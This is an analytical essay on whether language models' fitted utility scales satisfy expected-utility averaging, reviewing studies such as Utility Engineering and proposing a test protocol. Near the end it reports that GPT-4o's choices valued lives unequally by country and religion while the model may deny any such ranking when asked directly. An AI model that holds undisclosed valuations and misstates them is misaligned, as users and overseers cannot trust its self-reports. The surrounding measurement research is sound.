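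There is also some evidence that these scales don't carry over to other behaviour. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the text written for an outcome high on the model's own scale in 51.2 percent of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8 percent of the time.

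### Testing the axioms on investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the assumptions behind a single scale more directly. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and answered with a single letter. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, all twelve chose it. Depending on the model, choices were transitive in 85.7 percent (Claude 4.5 Haiku) to 100 percent of the trios that could be scored.

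The models did much worse on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than the other two in both return and risk should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B (a change in the odds by a factor of about 15) to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B (a factor of about 1.2).

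The scores exaggerate the difference between Gemma and Llama because Gemma's odds change far more with any difference in value. One extra percentage point of return, at the same risk penalty, multiplies Gemma's odds by about 4.4 but Llama's by only 1.04. The third portfolio shifts the comparison by the equivalent of roughly 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. Neither shift is negligible, since the returns offered ranged from 2 to 18 percent.

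Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity isn't. That is a mixed result for the expectation view, because weighted averages depend on intensities as well as order.

Their fitted utilities come closer to a test of averaging than the high accuracy in the replication does. A portfolio with an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent is a general outcome, and each return it might yield is an instance. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's utility is

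V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected return and R is the expected value of the squared return, which equals the variance plus μ². This is exactly the average of x − βx² over the possible returns x. For the seven open-weight models, the formula accounted for between 88.6 and 97.7 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred one portfolio to another.

A rule such as "take the expected return and subtract something for risk" would produce similar choices, so the good fit doesn't show that the models average utility over the possible returns. Every portfolio had a standard deviation of at least 10 percent, so the models were never asked to value a specific return on its own. Including certain returns among the options would test whether they average. With β = 0.004, the estimate for Gemma 4 31B and others, the example portfolio has a utility of 12 − 0.004 × (400 + 144) = 9.82. A certain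 return of about 10.2 percent has the same utility, so a model that averages should switch from the portfolio to the certain return at about 10.2 percent. If it switched at 8 percent instead, the formula would describe its choices among portfolios but not how it values individual returns.

### Reasoning before choosing

When a critic doubted that models have one utility function across contexts, Mantas Mazeika, first author of *Utility Engineering*, agreed that they don't. His example was the rate at which models trade lives in one country against lives in another, which moved much closer to one-for-one when the models reasoned before choosing. He compared the results without and with reasoning to psychology's "system 1" (quick intuition) and "system 2" (slow deliberation). He thinks that models still have utilities in a meaningful sense, but that the value they assign to a state of the world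 depends on how much computation they can use to consider it.

This fits the idea that a quick answer is a rough estimate and reasoning improves it. But a shift towards one-for-one could also mean that the model recalled the principle that all lives count equally and used it instead of its earlier valuation. The written reasoning could help to distinguish these explanations. It would discuss consequences and probabilities if the model was refining an estimate, but would only state the principle if the model was applying one. However, written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to how a model reached its answer.

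The averaging condition could hold when a model reasons before answering and fail when it doesn't, or the reverse. Because reasoning can change the utility of the general outcome or of its instances, a researcher has to elicit both with reasoning or both without it.

Reasoning before each answer doesn't guarantee a single ordering, though. DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons before it answers, had the highest effective number of orderings in the experiments by Chawla and colleagues, at 4.89 on the car dilemmas. Each run can follow a different argument to a different verdict, so the pooled answers may be a mixture even if the reasoning in every run is coherent. Having the model compare a, b, C and x in one run would show whether its answers within that run are consistent. The order of the questions would have to vary, because a model that has just chosen b over a may choose C over a merely to match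 its earlier answer.

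## Which probabilities should weight the instances?

Even a model with one stable set of utilities can appear to violate the averaging condition, because the average also depends on the weights, and the researcher may have the wrong ones. Suppose a model's fitted utility for "a person is harmed" is −4.5. With the weights of the running example the average over the instances is −2.7, so the model seems to rate the general outcome far too low. But the model may believe that 60 percent of the people who come to harm get a bruise, 25 percent break an arm and 15 percent die. The average is then −0.60 − 1.00 − 3.00 = −4.6, and the fitted utility is only 0.1 away from it. A model with a fitted utility of −2.8 would get the opposite verdicts:

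| Fitted utility | Gap if death has weight 0.05 (average −2.7) | Gap if death has weight 0.15 (average −4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| −4.5 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Moving one percentage point of probability from bruises to deaths lowers the average by 0.19, compared with only 0.03 for moving it to broken arms. So the weights of rare, severe instances need the most care, and those weights are also the hardest to estimate.

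### Four sources of weights

Real frequencies, such as injury statistics, have the advantage of not depending on the model's answers. But the averaging condition is about an agent's own beliefs, and a model that averages perfectly over false beliefs would fail a test that used the true figures. The statistics also depend on which people are included. Deaths are much rarer than one in twenty among everyone who gets hurt on a given day, but much more common among people whose injuries make the news. A single future event, such as the 2028 election, has no frequency.

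A researcher can also ask the model directly, "Given that a person is harmed, what is the probability that the person dies?" The answer comes closer to what the model believes, provided that the same probability influences its choices.

A third source is the share of each instance among the model's completions. The researcher has the model continue "A person is harmed. More precisely, the person …" many times and counts the bruises, broken arms and deaths. This doesn't require the model to report on itself, and *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues generally that asking a model can't replace measuring its probabilities. But people rarely write about bruises, so the shares reflect what people choose to write about as well as how often each harm happens. The method also needs large samples. With the original weights, the standard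 error of the average utility would be about 0.42 for 100 completions and 0.13 for 1,000.

Finally, weights can come from the model's choices, either through bets or through the odds that the odds-product test gets from overlapping general outcomes. They can't come from the utility of "a person is harmed", because that would make the test circular. In a bet, the model chooses between a prize that it wins if the harmed person died and the same prize with a stated chance, say 10 percent. The researcher raises the stated chance until the model switches to it. If the model avoids unknown odds, as Tak and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B, it will switch too early, and the weights for the three injuries will add up to less than 1.

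The four sources could easily disagree, as in these imaginary results:

| Source | Bruise | Broken arm | Death | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury statistics | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −2.70 |
| Bets | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −3.65 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −4.60 |
| Completions | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −7.10 |

Any fitted utility between −2.7 and −4.6 is within 0.5 of one of these averages. A researcher who picked the source after seeing the fitted utility could therefore report a good match almost regardless of what the model does.

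The source of the probabilities also affects how to read the main result in *Utility Engineering*, that the gap between a model's utility for a general outcome and the weighted average of its utilities for the instances shrank as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues don't state where their probabilities came from. If they used realistic estimates, a weak model might have averaged as well as a strong one but with less accurate beliefs about how likely each instance was. The trend would then show only that more capable models know more about elections. Repeating the analysis with each model's own probabilities would show whether the trend comes from better averaging or more accurate beliefs.

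### Are stated probabilities consistent?

Weighting instances by a model's own probabilities assumes that those probabilities are consistent. People's often don't seem to be. When people judge three or more exclusive possibilities one at a time, their probabilities typically add up to more than the probability they give the whole, and the excess grows with the number of possibilities. When two possibilities cover everything, the judgments add up to 1 on average. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out these patterns in 1994 in their *support theory*, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. On this theory, breaking an event into its components draws attention to them and makes the event seem more probable.

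Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found similar patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2, which are now several generations old. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, separately and in combinations. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that give zero if the judgments are coherent. For example, they took the probability of A plus that of "B and not A" minus that of "A or B". The models' totals were above zero when more terms were added than subtracted, as people's are. The larger models came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

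This need not mean that the underlying beliefs are incoherent. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, show that random noise around coherent beliefs produces the same pattern. In their account, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered episodes in which the event occurred, and misreads each episode with a small probability d. An event with true probability P then gets an average estimate of

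P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

The first term counts the occurrences that the person reads correctly, and the second counts the non-occurrences misread as occurrences. This noise pulls every estimate towards one half. For an event and its complement, the upward and downward pulls cancel, and the estimates add up to 1. For n exclusive events, the sum of the estimates exceeds the estimate for their union by (n − 1)d.

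The effect on the harm example is large even if the person misreads only one episode in twenty:

| Instance | Belief | Average estimate | Estimate rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 0.70 | 0.680 | 0.648 |
| Broken arm | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.262 |
| Death | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.050 | 1.000 |
| Average utility | −2.70 | | −3.50 |

Noise nearly doubles the weight of death, and rescaling doesn't correct this. Repeating the question doesn't either, because the estimates are already averages over many repetitions. If the noise account is right, however, the researcher can recover the original beliefs. With three exhaustive instances, the estimates add up to 1 + d, so a sum of 1.05 means that d is 0.05. The researcher then subtracts 0.05 from each estimate and divides the result by 0.90.

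Zhu and Griffiths prefer a related explanation, in which the judge combines a few remembered samples with a prior centred on one half. On average, this pulls estimates towards one half in exactly the same way, so the same correction would work. They also note that a judge who answered 0.5 to every question would produce a similar pattern without having coherent beliefs.

### Newer models

We can check the noise account against a recent experiment. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so on the noise account d is about 0.14. The formula then predicts an average probability of about 0.62 for statements of the form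 "the label is either Y or Z", which are true two times in three, and Jev's average matches this prediction.

But "the label is not X" describes the same event and got about 0.67. Noise that depends only on an event's probability can't explain a difference between two descriptions of one event. Support theory can't either, since it predicts a higher probability for the explicit list.

Qwen3.8-27B fits the noise account even less well. When Li and colleagues read its probabilities from the first word of its answer, those for the three labels added up to only 0.71, whereas noise should push the sum above 1. The sum for a label and its negation fell short of 1 by 0.26 on average when read from the first word, but exceeded 1 by 0.05 when the model wrote the probabilities out as numbers. So the weights a model states and those read from its first word can err in opposite directions.

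In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) report that probabilities for pairs of complementary events sum to almost exactly 1. This is encouraging, but probabilities for three or more instances can still fail to sum to 1. Jev's probabilities for "X" and "either Y or Z" also added up to 1 almost exactly on average, but its probabilities for the three separate labels did not. A researcher who needs weights for three or more instances therefore has to check the sum of the whole set.

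Asking for weights in words would lose still more information. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models translate eleven expressions into percentages. The percentages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, and those for "probable" and "improbable" to about 91 and 84. The paper compares this to the incoherence that support theory describes, although that theory describes sums above 100. Sums below 100 also aren't clearly a mistake, since someone can consistently use "likely" for 70 percent, "unlikely" for 15, and neither word for an even chance. The imprecision of words is a more practical problem. The models translated "possible" as about 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for people, and their answers varied more for "possible" than for any other expression.

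The best evidence that current models might have usable weights comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z)

Here z runs over mutually exclusive possibilities, such as three faults a machine might have. The equation has the same form as the averaging condition, with the probability of X in place of utility. Potash gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log, and asked for each probability in a separate call. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two sides of the equation differed on average by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

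Other models did worse, mainly when the records described probabilities in words and the claim had several linked parts. On such items, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was 0.80 in log-odds, or about 20 percentage points for probabilities near one half. General outcomes also come without numbers, so they may resemble these items more than the ones with exact figures. Even the small errors matter when an instance is rare and severe. If the weight of death is two percentage points too high and that of a bruise two points too low, the average utility is off by 0.38.

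Potash also separated unstable answers from inconsistent ones by asking some questions in three wordings. If the gap between the two sides changes with the wording and averages to zero, the model is only unstable. If the gap keeps the same sign, the model's judgments conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, but most of GLM's came from instability, while Gemini's largely persisted across wordings. Averaging over wordings would therefore improve GLM's weights much more than Gemini's.

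### What the wording adds

Suppose the weights are right, and the model still rates "a person is harmed" at about −1.8. It may have inferred something from the choice of words. A speaker who knew that someone had died would normally say so, and "a person is harmed" therefore suggests that nobody did. The relevant probability is then that of each instance given that someone *described* it as "a person is harmed". This is proportional to

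P(cᵢ given C) × P(the speaker says "C", given cᵢ)

For a death the second factor is close to zero. The comparison can add a further hint. If the other option is "a person breaks an arm", the phrase "a person is harmed" suggests some other harm, since the two options would otherwise overlap. The table shows the averages if the reader takes each hint as certain:

| What the reader infers | Bruise | Broken arm | Death | Average utility |
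|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −2.70 |
| Nobody died | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | −1.79 |
| It was not a broken arm | 0.93 | 0 | 0.07 | −2.27 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

A model that infers from "a person is harmed" that nobody died would prefer that outcome to a sprained wrist with a utility of −2, while a model that doesn't make this inference would prefer the sprain. Both models average correctly over the situations included in their interpretation of the sentence.

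The hint about the broken arm is a bigger problem for a fitted scale, because it appears only when the general outcome is compared with that instance. "A person is harmed" then has one utility in that comparison and another when the alternative is a kayak. A Thurstonian fit gives each outcome only one mean, so it blends the two utilities.

A description of an outcome can also be evidence about the rest of the world. A critic who reran some of the experiments in *Utility Engineering* made this point about the options in which people are saved from an illness. News that someone in Nigeria has been saved from malaria is good. The same news about someone in the United States is more ambiguous, because malaria is very rare there and the case might be a sign of an outbreak. A reader could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more than American ones.

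Before giving the malaria example, the critic had rerun the comparisons with each option reworded to also state that the people in the other option die. GPT-4o traded about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life with the original wording, and about 1.7 with the new wording. The rate for Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Mazeika replied to the malaria example that the actual prompts mention terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, so a rescue from it reveals little else. He also said that the prompts were deliberately about the states of the world that each observation implies. The rerun shows that the size of a fitted difference can depend heavily on what the options leave unstated. It doesn't isolate the effect of news, though, because the new wording also puts deaths into both options and makes clear that only one group survives.

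Researchers can weaken the hint that nobody died by explaining where the description comes from. The prompt could state that the description is an entry in a register with only two categories, "harmed" and "not harmed". The register would also record a death as "harmed", so the word would no longer suggest that the person survived. Adding "possibly fatally" to the sentence would be worse, because it could make the model overestimate the risk of death.

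### A test protocol

A test that takes these problems into account could run as follows.

1. Before collecting any choices, write a list of exclusive instances for each general outcome, including "a person is harmed in some other way". Have the model complete the general sentence a few hundred times to check the list. If many completions fit only the catch-all, split off the most common of them as new instances. The instances should differ widely in utility, since otherwise almost any weights give the same average.

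2. Obtain weights from two sources chosen in advance, such as stated probabilities and bets, and calculate a separate average for each. For stated probabilities, ask for one number per instance and use several wordings. Whether to ask about the instances together or separately seems to matter less than whether the model has to make them add up. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared these methods on problems with three exclusive options and known answers, using four models. The average error was 8.7 percentage points when the models had to make a joint answer add up to 100 percent. It was 7.4 when they answered jointly without this constraint and Jhang rescaled the results, and 7.0 when he did the same with separate answers. The difference between 7.4 and 7.0 was within the margin of error. In another of Jhang's experiments,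 asking for several weighted estimates of the same probability doubled the error on problems that required updating on evidence, from 5.1 points to 10.5, while asking the models to work through the arithmetic reduced it to 0.8.

3. Fit the utilities through shared third outcomes. Compare the general outcome and each of its instances with the same thirty or so unrelated outcomes, spread along the scale, but never with each other. No comparison then contains a hint such as "some harm other than a broken arm". Use the same prompt throughout, because utilities from different formats may not share a scale.

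4. Add a version that states the weights: "A person is harmed. There is a 60% chance that it is a bruise, a 25% chance that it is a broken arm and a 15% chance that it is fatal." Run it with each set of weights from step 2. This version no longer depends on the model's beliefs about injuries, and the stated chance of death overrides any hint that nobody died. If the model averages, its utility should also move by the right amount when the weights change, for example from −4.6 to −2.7 when the chance of death falls from 15 to 5 percent and the chance of a bruise rises to 70.

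The version with stated weights helps to locate the cause of a mismatch:

| General sentence | Version with stated weights | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the average | Matches the average | The model averages, with roughly the weights that the researcher used |
| Differs | Matches | The model uses other weights, or infers something from the wording |
| Differs | Differs | The model doesn't combine the utilities by averaging, or the fitted scale is distorted |
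| Matches | Differs | The match is a coincidence, or the model handles stated chances poorly |

If the general outcome's utility matches the weighted average of its instances' utilities under one source of weights but not the other, whether the model counts as consistent depends on which source better reflects its beliefs. Only further evidence about those beliefs can determine which source does. One option is to check whether the same source also gives the better match for other general outcomes.

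5. Put error bars on both sides of the equation. Studies often treat the average as exact and attribute all uncertainty to the general outcome's utility, but the average inherits errors from every instance and every weight. Suppose each fitted utility in the harm example has a standard error of 0.4. With the original weights, this contributes about 0.30 to the standard error of the average. If the weight of death has a standard error of two percentage points, and bruises absorb the difference, this contributes another 0.38. Together with the general outcome's own 0.4, the standard error of the gap is √(0.30² + 0.38² + 0.40²), or about 0.63, if the errors are independent. The 95 percent interval extends about 1.2 on either side. A fitted utility of −4.5 would then differ clearly from an average of −2.7, but one of −3.7 would not.

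The errors won't be fully independent, because all the utilities come from one fit. A bootstrap accounts for this. The researcher resamples the model's choices and its answers about probabilities with replacement, recalculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. Using several wordings of each general outcome also lets the researcher separate noise from persistent error, as Potash did for probabilities. With three wordings, the researcher averages each general outcome's gap over the wordings, squares that average, and takes the mean of these squares across outcomes. Subtracting a third of the variance between wordings from this mean removes the noise left in the averages. The square root of the result is the typical size of the persistent gap.

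A noisy test would produce an interval that includes zero for almost any model, so such an interval isn't enough to show that a model averages. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a gap would be negligible, say 0.5 on this scale, and claim a match only if the whole interval lies within that limit. With a standard error of 0.63, the interval would be too wide even if the measured gap were exactly zero. The standard error would have to be about 0.25 or less, which takes roughly six times as much data for both the utilities and the weights.

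## Does the fitted scale survive a change in granularity?

More data and better weights don't help if adding outcomes changes the fitted scale. Suppose a researcher adds ten specific injuries to a set whose only outcome about injury was "a person is harmed". The model's preferences stay the same, but every fitted utility may change, including those of the kayak and the carbon tax. Adding finer outcomes can change the unit of the reported utilities, the noise in the choices, which pairs are compared and the spacing of the scale. Some of these changes are harmless, but others can make a consistent model fail the averaging condition.

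### Standard scores depend on the whole set

A Thurstonian fit leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open, so researchers have to pick them. They often use standard scores, which means subtracting the mean of all the fitted utilities and dividing by their standard deviation. (The range of roughly −3 to 3 in *Utility Engineering* is what standard scores would produce.)

If three outcomes have utilities of −2, 0 and 2, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.63, so their standard scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Replacing the best outcome with ten versions of it, each with a utility of 2, raises the mean to 1.5, lowers the standard deviation to 1.19 and changes all the scores. The last column below shows how this affects the reported size of one fixed gap between a general outcome's utility and the average utility of its instances. A researcher using the original set would report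 the gap as an error of 0.20.

| Set | Scores of the worst, middle and best outcomes | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Best outcome split into ten | −2.94, −1.26, 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Middle outcome split into ten | −2.45, 0, 2.45 | 0.40 |
| Best and worst each split into ten | −1.02, 0, 1.02 | 0.17 |

The reported error more than doubles between the last row and the one above it, although the model's preferences are the same in both. The smallest errors that Mazeika and colleagues plotted for implicit lotteries were also around 0.2. Another study could get either 0.4 or 0.17 from the same model, depending on which set it used.

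Standardising can turn a pass into a fail if the general outcome and its instances come from separate fits. It can't do so within a single fit, because it shifts and stretches all the scores in the same way. In the example, the best outcome scores 1.22 in the set of three, while its ten versions score 0.42 in the larger set. Comparing these scores gives an error of 0.80 and a violation of the range condition, even though the model is indifferent between all eleven descriptions.

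### Noise and gaps in the scale

A model may choose less consistently when a description is vague. Suppose "a person is harmed" has a utility of −2.7 and is compared with an unrelated outcome at 0. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1, the model chooses the harm 0.3 percent of the time. If the vague description doubles the noise, the model chooses the harm 8.9 percent of the time. A fit that assumes equal noise for all outcomes would then assign the unspecified harm a utility of −1.35, making it seem half as bad as it is.

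The distortion pulls a vague outcome towards the outcomes it is compared with. Near the middle of the scale, those outcomes lie on both sides, so the pulls roughly cancel. A very bad outcome is compared mostly with better ones, so the fit places it too high, and it places a very good outcome too low for the corresponding reason.

Fitting a separate standard deviation for each outcome can correct this, but only if the outcome is compared with competitors at different distances from it on the utility scale. If the general outcome is compared only with the outcome at 0, a utility of −1.35 with ordinary noise and a utility of −2.7 with double noise predict the same share of wins. Adding a competitor at −1 distinguishes the two, because the general outcome beats it 36 percent of the time in the first case and 19.8 percent in the second.

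Even separate standard deviations don't help if the model sometimes ignores the content of the options. GPT-4o, for example, tends to answer "A" when it is unsure, and Mazeika and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favours "B". If a vague description triggers such a habit in a fifth of the answers, the general outcome wins half of those when both orders are averaged, which gives it at least 10 percent of the wins against any competitor. A win rate that levels off at 10 percent as the competitors improve is a sign of the habit, since in a Thurstonian fit it would keep falling towards zero.

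The opposite problem occurs when choices are too consistent. If a model prefers a bruise to a death in all 20 answers, the gap between them could be almost any size above about 1.1 standard deviations of the noise. Gaps of 3 and 6 standard deviations would both produce 20 out of 20 nearly every time. The fitted size then depends on indirect comparisons or, if there are none, on technical details such as when the fitting procedure stops.

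Adding injuries of intermediate severity makes it possible to estimate the distance between a bruise and a death. If these injuries lie one unit apart, the model prefers each to the next more severe one in about 84 percent of answers, and the fit can add up the steps. With 20 answers per step, each step has a standard error of about 0.34, so a gap of three steps has a standard error of about 0.6. Adding specific injuries can greatly change the fitted distance between a bruise and a death because the earlier answers barely constrained it.

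The experiments on saved lives in *Utility Engineering* also included sums of money, which Mazeika has said served as a "measuring stick" to sharpen the estimates. He said he would ideally have included the full set of about 500 outcomes, but the experiments were already expensive. He also said that the models ranked nearly all the sums below the saved lives. The money therefore did little to improve the estimated distances between the utilities of lives in different countries. Varying the number of lives probably helped most, since ten people from one country can rank between one and a hundred people from another.

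### Which pairs the algorithm selects

A finer set also changes which questions the researcher asks. Mazeika and colleagues' published algorithm adds pairs in batches of 500. A new pair normally has to be among the 10 percent with the smallest gap in fitted utility and among the 20 percent whose outcomes have appeared in the fewest comparisons. If too few pairs qualify, the algorithm loosens both limits and, as a last resort, fills the batch at random.

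Near-duplicates have small utility gaps by definition, so they could take up many of the comparisons. This is an inference from the algorithm, not a result that Mazeika and colleagues report. Suppose a set of 100 outcomes includes 30 similar injuries. The set has 4,950 pairs, so about 495 are in the lowest tenth by utility gap, and the injuries form 435 pairs. The default for a set of this size is to compare about 1,330 pairs, or 27 comparisons per outcome, which is fewer than the 29 other injuries available to compare with each injury. The limit on previous comparisons prevents the injuries from getting more than their share, but most of that share could still be comparisons between injuries.

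The fit would then order the injuries accurately but place them inaccurately relative to other outcomes. All 30 utilities could be too high or too low together, and averaging them wouldn't reduce this shared error. If the general outcome's position came from other comparisons, the full error would appear as a gap between the two sides of the averaging condition.

Some evidence indicates how much the choice of pairs matters. A critic who reran the experiments found obvious misplacements, such as $600,000 ranked above $800,000. Mazeika replied that the sums often fall in the right order when the researcher queries every pair, and recalled that utilities from the selected pairs correlated with those from all pairs at between 0.90 and 0.97. If both sets of utilities are standard scores and their differences follow a bell curve, these correlations imply that an outcome's two utilities differ by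 0.20 to 0.36 on average. The best models' errors on implicit lotteries are about the same size, so the choice of pairs alone could account for them.

Near-duplicates affect accuracy on held-out pairs too. Suppose a fit correctly predicts every choice between three outcomes with utilities of −2, 0 and 2. If ten equally good versions replace the best outcome, 45 of the 66 pairs are ties that no fit can predict better than chance, and accuracy drops to about 66 percent. Accuracy figures such as the 94.4 percent in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* therefore depend partly on how far apart the outcomes are, and a drop in accuracy after adding finer outcomes doesn't show that the model has become less coherent.

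### Curvature

A consistent model can also fail the averaging condition because the fitted scale is curved. Suppose the fitted utility is the square root of the utility that determines the model's choices between gambles. On the original scale, a general outcome has two equally likely instances worth 0 and 100, and the model values it at their average, 50. On the fitted scale, the instances are worth 0 and 10, and the general outcome is worth √50, or about 7.07. The instances now average 5, so the model fails the condition by 2.07.

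This could happen because the fit estimates the distance between two outcomes from how consistently the model chooses one over the other. If the model's valuations become noisier as they become larger, its choices between very good outcomes are less consistent, and a fit that assumes equal noise for every outcome places those outcomes too close together. The fitted scale is approximately a square-root scale when the noise grows with the square root of utility, and approximately logarithmic when the noise grows in proportion to utility.

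Giving each outcome its own standard deviation lets the fit represent the noise correctly, but the choices may contain almost no information about which scale is right. Suppose eight outcomes have fitted utilities of 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 12, each with a standard deviation of 1. Another fit squares these utilities, giving 25 to 144, and uses standard deviations of 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 24. The two fits' predictions differ by at most 0.3 percentage points for any pair, and even for the pair with the largest difference, it would take about 35,000 answers to separate them by two standard errors. But the choice of scale affects where a general outcome belongs. If the general outcome is an even chance of the first or last of these outcomes, its correct position on the first scale is 8.5 if gambles are valued by averaging utilities on that scale, and 9.19 if they are valued by averaging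 on the second.

Explicit lotteries can provide the missing information. The table shows what a researcher would find in the square-root example at different stated chances of the better instance.

| Chance of the better instance | Utility that governs gambles | Fitted utility | Average of the fitted utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 5.00 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 7.07 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 75 | 8.66 | 7.5 |

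Squaring the fitted utilities makes all three lotteries match their expected utilities, and the researcher can then square the utilities of implicit lotteries before testing them. But a model with a linear scale could produce the same table if it gave too much weight to the better instance, for example by treating a 50% chance like a 71% chance. A lottery between two other outcomes distinguishes these explanations. For an even chance of outcomes with fitted utilities of 6 and 10, the lottery's fitted utility should be 8.25 if the scale is curved and 8.83 if the model overweights the better outcome.

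This also helps when neither the general sentence nor the version with stated weights matches the average, a case the test protocol left open. If one curve makes many different explicit lotteries match, the scale is probably wrong, but if each lottery needs its own curve, the model probably doesn't average.

### Ratings in isolation and in comparison

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) provides evidence that a model's valuations can be curved in one setting and straight in another. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how happy or unhappy gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 would make them, on a scale from −50 to 50. They fitted a power curve to each model's ratings, in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the amount doubles the rating, while an exponent near 0 means that gains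 of any size get almost the same rating.

When nine chat models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. Marks and Vollberg also tested two of these models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, with their own earlier ratings in view and with all the amounts in one list. They repeated this with percentage changes in a stock price:

| Exponent for the two models | Separate prompts | Earlier ratings in view | All in one list |
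|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling task | 0.16–0.20 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.87–0.98 |
| Stock-trading task | 0.26–0.43 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.98–0.99 |

The difference is large enough to change the result of an averaging test. Suppose a model values an even chance of winning some sum or nothing as much as half the sum for certain. With the exponent of 0.2 from separate prompts, half the sum gets 87 percent of the rating of the whole sum, while the two instances, winning the sum and winning nothing, average 50 percent, so the model would fail the test badly. With the exponent of 0.95 from a list, half the sum gets 52 percent, and the model would nearly pass.

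Models did choose roughly as if money had constant value. Five of the nine took a gamble at least 94 percent of the time when its expected payout was higher than the sure option's, and at most 10 percent of the time when it was lower. Most were still somewhat cautious, usually taking the sure option when the expected payouts were equal. Ratings from separate prompts would therefore poorly predict how these models value gambles.

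In the separate ratings, eight of the nine models generally rated gains more strongly than equal losses, another distortion that largely disappeared in the choices. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 to £12 almost the maximum rating, but put losses of the same size only about halfway to the minimum. On such a scale, an average over instances that include both gains and losses would be too high.

Fitted utilities come from forced choices, which always involve a comparison. Marks and Vollberg expected choices to resemble the comparative ratings more than the isolated ones, which is mildly reassuring for Thurstonian scales. However, a forced choice shows the model only two outcomes, not a whole list. Also, unlike injuries, money has a unit, which makes it easy to spread ratings evenly. List ratings have their own drawback here, because a model that spreads them over the available range may change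 them when the researcher adds finer outcomes.

### Exchange rates

The best-known numbers from fitted scales are exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues calculated them by fitting utilities for several quantities N of each good and drawing a curve through them:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is the steepness of the curve, and b is the utility of a single unit. To find how many units of good X are worth one unit of good Y, set the two utilities equal. If both curves have the same steepness, a ln N + b_X = b_Y, and therefore

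N = e^((b_Y − b_X) / a)

Rescaling all utilities together doesn't change an exchange rate. Multiplying every utility by k and adding m turns the difference in b into k(b_Y − b_X) and the steepness into ka, and k cancels. Standardising over a different set of outcomes therefore changes the reported error of an averaging test but not an exchange rate. In principle, transforming the scale nonlinearly doesn't change an exchange rate either, because outcomes with equal utility remain equal.

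But exchange rates are very sensitive to an error that affects only one good. If b_Y is 0.2 too high, the rate is too high by a factor of e^(0.2/a), which depends heavily on the steepness:

| Steepness a | Factor from an error of 0.2 in b | Difference in b behind a rate of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.23 |

With a steepness of 0.1, a tenfold difference in the value of lives corresponds to a difference of only 0.23 on the fitted scale. A shift of that size could come from any of the sources above, such as a vague description or an unlucky selection of pairs.

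In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o traded roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for the life of one atheist. It also valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny any such ranking when asked directly. They left out goods for which the mean squared error of the curve exceeded 0.05, which permits a typical error of up to 0.22 for each quantity. If a curve at this limit rests on eight quantities with independent errors, its height in the middle has a standard error of about 0.08. One standard error then changes the rate by a factor of 1.2 at a steepness of 0.5 and 2.2 at a steepness of 0.1. (Mazeika says that most of the curves fit very well, so the typical error should be smaller.)

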